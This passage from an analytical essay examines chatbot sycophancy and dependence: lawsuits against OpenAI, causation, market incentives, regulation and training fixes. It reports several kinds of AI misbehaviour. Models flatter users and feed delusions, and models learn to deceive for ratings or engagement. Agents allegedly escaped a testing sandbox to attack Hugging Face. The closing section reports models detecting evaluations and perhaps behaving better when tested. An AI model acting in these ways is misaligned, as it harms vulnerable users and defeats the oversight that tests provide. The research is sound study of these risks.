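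Sycophancy and dependence are central to the eight cases that began the proceeding. Five concern the suicides of Adam Raine, 16; Amaurie Lacey, 17; Zane Shamblin, 23; Joseph Ceccanti, 48; and Joshua Enneking, whose age the lawyers' memorandum gives as 26 in one place and 32 in another. The plaintiffs in the other three cases, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop a delusional disorder.

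All eight lawsuits allege that GPT-4o was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn people. Four of the families also argue that OpenAI broke the California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That will be hard to prove if "deliberately" requires someone at the company to have wanted the result, since nobody there set out to make the model harm people. A design claim fits the facts OpenAI has admitted more easily, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

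OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", which suggests that it will argue, as Character.AI did, that product law doesn't apply. The Florida ruling doesn't bind California's courts. Courts have also split over social media. One California judge dismissed a design claim because Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state examined each feature separately. The National Law Review expects AI companies to also invoke Section 230, a federal law that fits chatbots poorly because it shields online services from claims over content that other people post, and chatbots write their own replies.

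The plaintiffs may also have to show that a safer design was feasible. They could argue that OpenAI could have given thumbs-up ratings less weight. AI developers could answer that nobody programs a chatbot's individual replies and that even its makers can't fully explain them, but the plaintiffs can make their argument without explaining any particular reply. Their lawyers expect to question at least 20 company witnesses and collect terabytes of records, which could include how much weight OpenAI gave the ratings, a detail missing from its public explanations.

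State governments have brought a different set of cases, in which flattery plays a smaller part.

| Lawsuit against OpenAI | Filed | Main complaint | Role of sycophancy and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated California cases | From August 2025 | Defective design and failure to warn | Central |
| Florida | June 2026 | Similar to that of the eight states | Similar to that of the eight states |
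| Eight states, separately | 14 October 2026 | Misleading claims that ChatGPT was safe | Evidence of manipulation |
| California | 16 November 2026 | Cyberattacks by AI agents during testing | Not the basis of the suit |

The eight states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main accusation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company promised safety, especially to parents, while its products were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependence. They also object to its collection of children's data and to agents that acted against their users' intentions.

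Because the states' main claim is about misleading statements, they might win without proving that flattery injured any particular person. Arizona also challenges ChatGPT's design. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling parents or friends. Reporters found similar behavior in Adam Raine's conversations.

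The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state also accuses OpenAI of poor monitoring and of misleading the public about its safeguards. The suit's only real connection with the dependence cases is the charge that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety.

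Several private suits also have little to do with flattery, so counting every lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence about approval feedback would greatly overstate the case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege the chatbot gave their daughter dangerous advice about reducing her medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers a similar claim, and a proposed class action concerns children's data.

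OpenAI's public replies have been brief. It answered the eight states by pointing to its safeguards, which it said it continues to strengthen. After California sued, it told reporters that it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university, the company has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

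In an earlier statement from 2025, a spokeswoman said that OpenAI was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior". This comes closer to a defense in the dependence cases, because "existing" implies that the users' problems began before they used the chatbot.

### Whether the chatbot caused the crisis

When someone breaks down after months of talking to a chatbot, the chatbot may have brought on a crisis in a person who was well, worsened one that had already begun, or made no difference. Transcripts from the final week could look much the same in all three cases.

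Some of the people in these cases were mentally ill before the reported harm. Georgetown Law describes a man diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic relationship with ChatGPT, behaved more and more erratically, and died after charging at police officers with a knife. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

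A previous diagnosis doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Many people with bipolar disorder live stably for years, and a companion that agrees with every grand idea could end a stable period. American injury law has long held defendants responsible for harming an unusually fragile person, even if a sturdier person would have escaped harm. But the diagnosis makes it harder to say how the man would have fared without ChatGPT.

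Mental illness can also cause heavy chatbot use. People entering a manic episode often sleep little and are full of ideas, and a chatbot is available when everyone else is asleep. Long nights of conversation before a breakdown may therefore be an early symptom, though a family reading the logs afterwards would naturally see them as the cause.

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide after using it even if it contributed to none of the deaths. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide annually. Many of them would have talked to it in their last months, and some of those conversations would be disturbing to read.

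By the same arithmetic, a real effect could go unnoticed. If ChatGPT doubled the suicide risk of the 1.2 million users who showed heightened attachment, and their risk had been average before, there would be 108 more deaths a year, but the total would rise only from 72,000 to 72,108. That change would be too small to detect in national statistics. A flat suicide rate is therefore no evidence that chatbots are harmless, even though a few dozen cases are no evidence of an epidemic.

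Mathias Habib's case would be the strongest evidence that a chatbot can start a crisis, if his family's account is accurate. He had no known illness, and according to the lawsuit, ChatGPT raised the dark ideas first. However, relatives and police sometimes cannot find any warning signs of a suicide, especially among teenagers, who can be very good at hiding distress. A lack of known problems is therefore weaker evidence than a doctor's assessment from before the conversations began.

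Transcripts can mislead too, because the public sees the parts that lawyers and reporters choose. Adam Raine's last exchange doesn't show that ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis line, but someone who read only those suggestions would think it had behaved well. OpenAI has complete logs of its users' chats, unless they were deleted, and the order in the stalking case shows that a court can make it hand them over.

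Complete logs would show whether the user or the chatbot first raised a false belief, and whether the chatbot answered the user's doubts honestly. Medical records would show whether symptoms came before the heavy use. The chatbot becomes a much more likely cause if a delusion fades within days of the user losing access and returns when the conversations resume, as doctors sometimes see with a drug's side effects.

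The timing of model changes offers another clue about whether a chatbot contributed to harm. The parents of Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). A change in one person after an upgrade could easily be chance, but a rise in signs of distress across millions of users in the same week would be harder to attribute to chance.

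A chatbot's failure to stop a crisis is easier to show, because it is visible in the transcript and researchers can test whether another model does better. In October 2025 the children's media group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. It still couldn't recognize a harmful pattern that developed over many exchanges, although OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

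These tests suggest that some of GPT-4o's failures were avoidable, which helps the plaintiffs. They don't show that a better reply would have saved anyone, since a person determined to hear agreement might have ignored it or opened another app.

OpenAI may already have better evidence than any court has seen on whether its chatbot caused these harms. If it kept the records from its A/B test of the April 2025 update, it could compare how often users of the new and old versions later showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent. Such a test assigns versions at random, so prior illness and heavy use would be about equally common in both groups and could not explain a difference.

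The comparison would need only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. If 0.07% of users on the old version showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the flattering version raised that rate by half, a test with about 112,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. However, the groups would have had to stay on their versions for weeks, and a launch test may last only days. A more validating chatbot might also lead people to reveal delusions they would otherwise have hidden, so the signs could become more common without any increase in illness.

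## Why sales and competition leave the harm unpriced

A company that could trace a user's breakdown to its chatbot would still need a reason to prevent the next one. Customers usually supply that reason by abandoning products that hurt them. Flattery may escape this discipline, according to an argument with four steps:

1. People choose and pay for a chatbot according to how its answers feel when they read them.
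2. The harm from flattery comes later, happens to few users and is hard to trace back to the chatbot.
3. The price that people are willing to pay therefore includes the pleasure of flattery but leaves out the harm.
4. A company that removes flattery can therefore lose customers to one that keeps it.

A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning loses them quickly, because they fall ill the same night and remember where they ate. To blame the chatbot, Ruth would have to connect a month of lonely hospital visits with a reply she had enjoyed, and then work out how her sister would have responded to a gentler letter. Most other users are never seriously harmed, so they recommend the chatbot sincerely.

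### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1,000 subscribers, and flattery makes its chatbot feel worth an extra $2 a month to each of them, or $24,000 a year in total. Suppose flattery also does $50,000 of harm to one subscriber each year by feeding a delusion that leads him to lose his job. With these invented figures, flattery is a net loss of $26,000 a year, yet all 1,000 subscribers, including the one it will harm, will pay more for it.

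If the company raises its price by $1 a month, it captures half the felt value, or $12,000 a year, and its customers still feel they have a bargain. If the company had to pay for the harm every time, it would drop the flattery. If it pays only with probability p, it gains by dropping the flattery when

50,000p > 12,000, which means p > 0.24.

So as long as the company expects to pay in fewer than 24% of such cases, flattery remains profitable.

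Suppose that $30,000 of the harm falls on the man and $20,000 on his wife, who pays for his care. His share is an internality and hers is an externality. A subscriber who understood the risk would compare $24 a year of pleasure with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $30,000, an expected loss of $30, and would refuse to pay for flattery. A clear warning could therefore solve the problem. But if $20,000 fell on him and $30,000 on his wife, a well-informed subscriber who thought only of himself would still buy, because his expected loss would be only $20. Most people do care about their families, but a warning to users protects those families only as far as the users care about them.

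The result also depends on how rare the harm is. Using the same figures, flattery's benefits equal its harms if it seriously hurts about one subscriber in 2,083 a year, and below that rate it does more good than harm. Nobody has measured the real rate. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, but we can't use that estimate as the rate of harm because ChatGPT may not have caused those signs. We can conclude from the argument that a market can sustain harmful flattery, but not that the flattery now on sale does more harm than good.

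Competition can make honesty more expensive. Suppose a rival keeps flattering people, and 200 of the 1,000 subscribers would switch to it if the company stopped. At a profit of $10 a month on each, honesty would cost the company $24,000 a year, and the 24% threshold would double to 48%. If 500 people would switch, honesty would cost $60,000, more than the harm itself, so the company would keep flattering people even if it were certain to pay for the damage.

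This changes if the flattering rival also has to pay for the harm. If it always paid, it would need an extra $50 a year from each subscriber for something they value at $24, so it would lose money or customers. Liability therefore works much better when it applies to every company in the market, and worse when users can move to an app beyond the courts' reach.

### Use that people regret

Well before chatbots became popular, economists studied products that people overuse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone browsing a feed of posts or videos as having two selves. An impulsive self takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. A reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and whether to leave when the impulsive self isn't hooked. In the model, the reflective self's preferences are what the person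 really wants, but the company sees only how long she stays.

In their model, v is the average value of an item to her reflective self, and W is what she could gain by doing something else with the time. After each item there is a probability q that she still wants more, and a probability p that the item hooks her impulsive self. They call p the content's "moreishness". Her expected visit is

items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

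net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit she wants, and the second covers the part after she has had enough. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75.

| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed per visit | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because she stops visiting | 0 |

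If a company raised p step by step, the user's visits would double in length while her benefit fell to nothing. Then she would suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". A company that cared only about her happiness would make the same choices if it took long visits as proof that she was happy.

Some moreishness can be good for her, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. If each item's value rises with p, so that v = 2 + p, her benefit peaks at 5 when p is 0.5. But visits keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.88, when her benefit is back to zero. A warm chatbot might follow a similar pattern, with warmth helping people up to a point and then only keeping them in the conversation longer.

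In this model, the user's losses are limited because her reflective self correctly estimates the value of her visits and stays away once that value is negative. A user has no such protection if the chatbot has persuaded her that it is helping. She can keep visiting while she gets steadily worse off, and her high return rate will make the chatbot look successful.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) measured the self-control problem for social media in *Digital addiction*, using a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, and six weeks after the payments stopped it was still 8% lower than in the comparison group, so part of people's use was habit. Other participants got an app that let them set their own daily limits. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their social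 media use fell by 16% over twelve weeks. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were happy with their own use.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers estimate the loss at $4.62 per person every three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in benefits, so people can be harmed by overusing a product and still be better off having it.

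These estimates are for social media in the first year of the pandemic, so the 31% can't be applied to ChatGPT. Flattery also differs from overuse. The participants who set limits knew they had a problem. A man who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night may know it too, and a limit could help him. But Ruth thinks she got good advice, so she wouldn't pay for protection against it.

### Competing for people who like to hear they are right

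Newspapers faced a version of this problem before chatbots did. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) analysed what happens when readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and newspapers can slant their stories. When readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate. When they disagree, newspapers divide the market and slant towards the extremes, though a reader could still get an unbiased account by comparing them all.

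A newspaper has to print the same story for all its readers, but a chatbot can slant each answer to the person asking. Ruth and her sister could describe their quarrel to the same chatbot on the same evening and each be told that she was right. Comparing several chatbots would help Ruth less than comparing newspapers helps a reader, because the chatbots might all side with her.

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, studied competition between free services that earn money from users' attention. Each service can make itself more addictive, which makes it less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. Competition pushes addictiveness down because people can more easily refuse to join an unpleasant service when they have others. It also pushes addictiveness up because each company wants to take time from its rivals. If people have little attention to spare, the upward pressure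 is stronger, and more competition leaves users worse off. When addictiveness is costly to build, companies may even choose more of it than is good for their own profits, so they might all gain from a rule that restrained everyone.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of competition by tuning language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. These results may not carry over to real people asking a chatbot for private advice, but they fit the finding of Williams and colleagues that a model can learn to deceive people simply because deception earns better ratings.

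*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion, that an emotional-support chatbot that gains from keeping people engaged can deceive a user without harming her. In its model, the chatbot knows whether she needs support and sometimes tells her she does when she doesn't. Suppose she needs support on 20% of evenings and will talk only if she is at least 50% sure she needs it. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell the truth on the evenings she needs support and to lie on a quarter of the others. She then talks to it on 40% of evenings instead of 20%. The paper finds no harm because her payoff is 0.4, the same as if she never used the chatbot.

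That conclusion depends on comparing the lying chatbot with no chatbot. If she used an honest one, the same formula would give her a payoff of 0.5. The lies therefore take away the entire benefit the chatbot could have provided. The model also assumes she makes the best use of what the chatbot tells her, allowing for how often it lies, and few users could do that.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), the most hopeful of these theories, describes a user who sees how each competing AI will behave in conversation before she chooses one. Competition then gets her nearly as good a result as an AI perfectly aligned with her interests would. The paper suggests this could describe an employer who tries out several providers before signing a contract. Ruth can't see in advance how a chatbot will behave. If she tried three on her letter and kept the one she liked best, her test would favour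 flattery.

### How well the premises hold up

The best test so far, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), suggests that people don't want ever more flattery. If they did, competition would keep supplying it. The study gave 1,500 people a series of decisions about things like investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or decided alone.

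The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering chatbot. People found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

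This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people were 13% more inclined to return to an affirming chatbot. But those experiments compared affirmation with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fair amount of flattery with a lot. People may like flattery up to a point and then tire of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All favoured the user's side, but they had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

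So competition probably increases flattery only up to a point, which limits the argument's last step. But that point depends on what users like, and users barely noticed what they lost through the extra flattery. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate where a right answer existed. The extra flattery removed most of that convergence and seems to have reduced the gain in accuracy, while making people more certain that they had chosen well.

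The study also found that even a fairly sycophantic ordinary chatbot improved decisions, though 82% of the experts surveyed had expected it to push people further towards their initial views. But the tasks involved little pride or hurt, unlike Ruth's quarrel with her sister, and Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may do more damage where people's identity or ego is at stake.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update is also evidence against the argument, because it came within days, long before any court could have acted. It shows that a company can quickly face consequences for flattery its users notice. It doesn't show that users will punish flattery they mistake for good judgement. The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic.

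Rare harms can also cost a company money by damaging its reputation. One widely reported death could cost it far more in lost customers than the $50,000 in the example, even if no one proves the cause in court. A well-known company therefore has a strong reason to prevent harms that make the news. This incentive is much weaker for harms that no reporter will hear about, such as a family quarrel, and for small apps that could reopen under another name.

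Many buyers want accuracy above all. A programmer finds out within minutes whether the chatbot's code runs, and an employer can test several products before paying for one. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and similar work. The argument is therefore much weaker for work tools than for personal advice. If a company sells the same model to both markets, its business customers' demand for accuracy may also protect Ruth a little, but not fully. A model can be accurate with spreadsheets and still flatter people who ask about their relatives, as Anthropic's own figures for relationship advice suggest.

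Some adults knowingly prefer a warm companion. A widower who enjoys his companion's praise for his cooking, knowing it would praise anything he cooks, isn't making a mistake. The pleasure is worth $24 a year to him, and removing flattery for everyone would take that benefit away to protect someone else. This is a strong objection to a blanket ban, but it doesn't address harm to other people, and it applies only to users who know they are being flattered. Many of the people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues called the affirming chatbot objective or fair, so they could not have been knowingly choosing flattery.

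### Subscriptions, advertising and usage fees

How a company charges affects which behaviour it profits from. Suppose it could end replies with a small hook that would lead each user to send ten more messages a month, and each message costs 1 cent in computing. The table shows the monthly gain or loss per user at invented prices.

| How the company charges | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Net effect |
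|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription, no effect on renewals | 0¢ | 10¢ | −10¢ |
| $20 subscription, one more user in 100 renews | 20¢ | 10¢ | +10¢ |
| Advertising worth 2¢ a message | 20¢ | 10¢ | +10¢ |
| Usage fee of 3¢ a message | 30¢ | 10¢ | +20¢ |

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, companies that charge a fixed price and earn nothing from attention choose not to make their services addictive at all. Users aren't always better off under this pricing, because competition for their attention can sometimes force companies to offer them a better deal.

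This result is less reassuring about flattery than about endless scrolling. In their model, an addictive feature makes a service less worthwhile to join, so a company funded by subscriptions has no reason to add one. Flattery can make a service seem more worthwhile, so people may pay more for it or renew for longer. A company that replaced advertising with subscriptions would therefore still have a reason to flatter people, even though it would lose a reason to waste their time.

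Usage fees reward a company for every extra message, and Anderson and colleagues object that this favours more interaction even when the user would be better off with less. But users who pay by the message also have a financial reason to stop and can see what the conversation is costing, unlike users on a free or flat-rate plan.

Advertising also gives a company a reason to favour sponsors. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026). Users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. OpenAI says the advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but users may still trust the answers less or share less about themselves. In a survey of 1,000 American users that the paper cites, 27%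 said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

Advertising still brings in little per user. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million in February, so $1 billion a year is about $1.10 each. A subscriber at $20 a month pays more than 200 times as much. OpenAI therefore gains far more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by showing them a few more advertisements, and making them feel understood may help with both.

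Banning advertisements could also hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Ji and colleagues model a single company that chooses the quality of its answers, the amount of advertising and the price of each plan. In their model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, although some paying users end up worse off. A moderate cap on advertising can serve users better than either a ban or no limit. The model doesn't include flattery or dependence, and these could justify a tighter cap.

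### Making companies pay for the harm

Courts can make companies pay for harm that prices don't reflect. Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of social media addiction suits to reach trial. Allcott and colleagues think such verdicts could give companies a stronger incentive to consider the harm their designs do to users, though the law remains unsettled.

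In the worked example, the company will give up flattery only if it expects to pay in at least 24% of cases. Suppose half of the people who suffer serious harm connect it with the chatbot, a third of those sue, and half of those win. The company then pays in about 8% of cases, well short of the threshold. Damages of three times the loss would lower the threshold to 8%, which would be just enough. A 0.2% yearly chance of a $6 million award would also offset the $12,000 the company earns from flattery.

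Large awards could therefore change companies' behaviour even if most victims never sue, but they could also make companies too cautious. The cheapest way to avoid being sued over personal advice is to stop giving it, and then Ruth would lose the frank reply as well as the flattering one. Liability can also discourage a company from measuring harm, because records showing that it knew of a danger would help plaintiffs. A duty to measure harm, or to share data with independent researchers, would reduce this problem.

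Courts also need a way to tell a harmful design from a merely enjoyable one. Allcott and colleagues propose asking whether users would want the feature if they chose in advance. A good story that keeps someone up late would pass that test, but a notification he wishes he could ignore would not. The test could work for flattery too. If Ruth had chosen before she wrote her letter, she would probably have asked for an honest opinion.

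### What the rules reach

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, is the clearest example of a statute that lets users sue. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, keep a safety protocol, and provide extra safeguards for minors. They must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

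*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) lets anyone injured by a violation claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum matters because few people would sue over a $200 loss, and few lawyers would take the case. In the worked example, 13 successful claims a year at $1,000 each would cost the company more than it earns from flattery.

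But the user has to show that the company broke one of the law's rules, and those rules don't forbid flattery. A company could make every required disclosure, follow its crisis protocol and still praise Ruth's letter. Future of Privacy Forum also says it is uncertain which general-purpose chatbots the law covers. The law doesn't stop people from suing on other grounds, such as a defective design.

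From July 2027, operators must report each year on their protocols for suicidal thoughts and on how often they referred users to crisis services. The Daily Journal notes that the law provides no civil penalties, so enforcement depends on private suits. The referral counts will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that a chatbot detects distress well, or that it attracts many distressed users or causes much of the distress itself.

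Other governments have used different powers, as the table shows.

| Measure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | Crisis protocols and regular reminders that the companion is not human |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened September 2025 | Orders requiring seven companies to explain how they test for harm to minors and earn money from engagement |
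| Italy's action against Replika | Block in 2023, €5 million fine in 2025 | Unlawful use of personal data and inadequate age checks |
| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Published December 2025 | Warnings about overuse, intervention in crises, and limits on designing for dependence |

New York's law is closest to California's, but the state's attorney general enforces it and can seek penalties, so users don't have to find a lawyer first. But reminding users that a companion chatbot is a machine may do little against flattery, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies sway people just as much when they know an AI wrote them.

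The American inquiry covers the link between engagement and revenue, which the state laws don't address. It could reveal how companies use ratings in training, but an order to provide information doesn't require a company to change anything. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general also wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies, but their letter isn't a law.

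Italy's regulator imposed a substantial cost on Replika's maker under rules unrelated to flattery. The company could have complied by checking ages properly and establishing a lawful basis for using people's data, without making its companions any less clingy.

The California and New York laws mainly govern disclosure, age and crisis response, and neither limits how much weight a company gives to thumbs-up ratings or return visits when it trains a model. The Chinese draft comes closer because it would forbid companies from designing chatbots with the goal of causing addiction or dependence or replacing human companionship. But it could still fail to cover a model that learns from ratings to foster dependence, even if no one chose that as a goal.

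## Changing what the model is rewarded for

A company can change how it trains its chatbot without a court order. It can give user ratings less weight, penalise flattery, test for it before launch, ask users to rate replies again weeks later, train on written principles, or offer a franker mode. Each remedy judges replies by something other than immediate approval, but a model may learn to exploit the new measure too.

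### Less weight on ratings, and a penalty for flattery

The simplest remedy is to give thumbs ratings less weight in the reward signal. In Meta's experiment, the version trained with the smaller weight on hearts lost less helpfulness. But even a weight of zero wouldn't remove all flattery, because models show some sycophancy before preference training.

A company that ignored ratings would also lose useful complaints. It can keep them by using ratings to find faults rather than to reward approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section, in its chapter on hallucinations, on how the model performed in cases that users flagged. If a company used Ruth's thumbs-down to look for faults, a reviewer would check the frank reply, find nothing wrong and leave the model unchanged.

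A company can also penalise flattery directly. Papadatos and Freedman did this by looking inside a reward model, which represents each reply it reads as a long list of numbers called activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers, to distinguish sycophantic replies from others. The probe gives each reply a score S, which is positive if the reply looks sycophantic. They subtracted this from the original reward R:

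R̂ = R − λS.

λ sets the size of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three quarters as much between replies as the original reward did.

The covariance formula for how training changes a trait shows how strong this penalty is. At the start of training, the average probe score rises only if

Cov(S, R) > λ · Var(S),

which, with their choice of λ, means that the correlation between S and R must exceed 0.75. Raters' preference for agreement is usually much weaker than that, so the penalty should win.

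Researchers tested a penalty of this kind in an experiment with comments on poems. With the original reward, comments followed the user's taste more closely as the researchers chose from more drafts, up to 32. Adding the penalty made them follow it less. The experiment used small open models that are now outdated.

The test doesn't detect flattery that stays the same whatever the user's opinion. For example, a chatbot that calls every poem brilliant gets a perfect score.

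The penalty also works only as well as the probe. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of only 0.2 with real flattery in conversations about family quarrels. Real flattery will then increase if its correlation with the original reward exceeds 0.15 (0.75 × 0.2), which is quite plausible. Papadatos and Freedman acknowledge earlier research showing that probes can be brittle. Choosing the best of 32 drafts is also a weaker test than reinforcement learning, which searches much harder for high-scoring replies, including flattering ones that the probe doesn't detect.

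Other direct methods have had trouble outside the setting researchers built them for. Papadatos and Freedman describe an experiment by Wei and colleagues, who trained models on examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by 20% on average on survey questions about language research, the subject of the training examples, but not on questions about politics or philosophy. Rimsky and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that seemed to represent sycophancy. Subtracting it made the model less sycophantic, but so did adding it, so the direction can't have represented sycophancy alone.

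### Tests that can block a launch

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let bad behaviour block a release. Its best-known sycophancy test measures how often a model gives sycophantic replies to a fixed set of prompts, and GPT-5 did much better on it than GPT-4o. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores for two 2025 models: 5.2 for the main version of GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

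In October 2025, OpenAI added a separate test for emotional reliance, in which a language model checks whether ChatGPT's replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. A reply that encouraged a user to drop her friends might fail. Praise for Ruth's letter would probably pass, because it is bad advice but doesn't encourage her to depend on the chatbot.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that led to 65–80% fewer replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations. That is a large improvement, but how many replies still fall short depends on the starting rate. If 10% fell short before the update, 2–3.5% still would.

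Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is broader. The company's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 test sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. An "investigator" model plays the user, invents the circumstances and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript out of 10 on each of several dozen traits. The audit defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". It has separate scores for encouraging delusions and for acting in ways that are good for the user.

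The judge scores every transcript for every trait, even when the scenario gives the model little chance to show it. If 100 of the 2,100 scenarios invited flattery and an update raised the sycophancy score in those from 2 to 6, the overall average would rise by only 0.19 points. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models.

In these comparisons, the September 2026 model was less sycophantic than earlier Claude models, but it was also less warm than Claude Mythos 5 and more of a "wet blanket". Claude Sonnet 5 had also been less flattering and more discouraging, so this may be a recurring side effect of training against flattery. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best overall audit results of any model so far. The audit also covers misuse, deception and dangerous actions, so that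 result doesn't establish that Opus 5.5 flatters people less. On mental health, Anthropic found it about as good as Opus 5.

OpenAI's recent models are harder to compare. The GPT-6 Astra card covers a mental health test with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies. But none of the headings in its chapters on safety, health, hallucinations and alignment mentions sycophancy, although the subject may come up under another name. In a note added to the card on 9 September, OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't prove that a model is reliable in other settings.

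Models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It handled this well, refusing to make her major life decisions and directing her towards a therapist and the people in her life. Nobody had mentioned a test, but when researchers used a tool that translates a model's activations into words, the output described the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The translations may be inaccurate, and the model might treat a real user just as well. Still, the finding makes good results in emotional-support tests less reassuring. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

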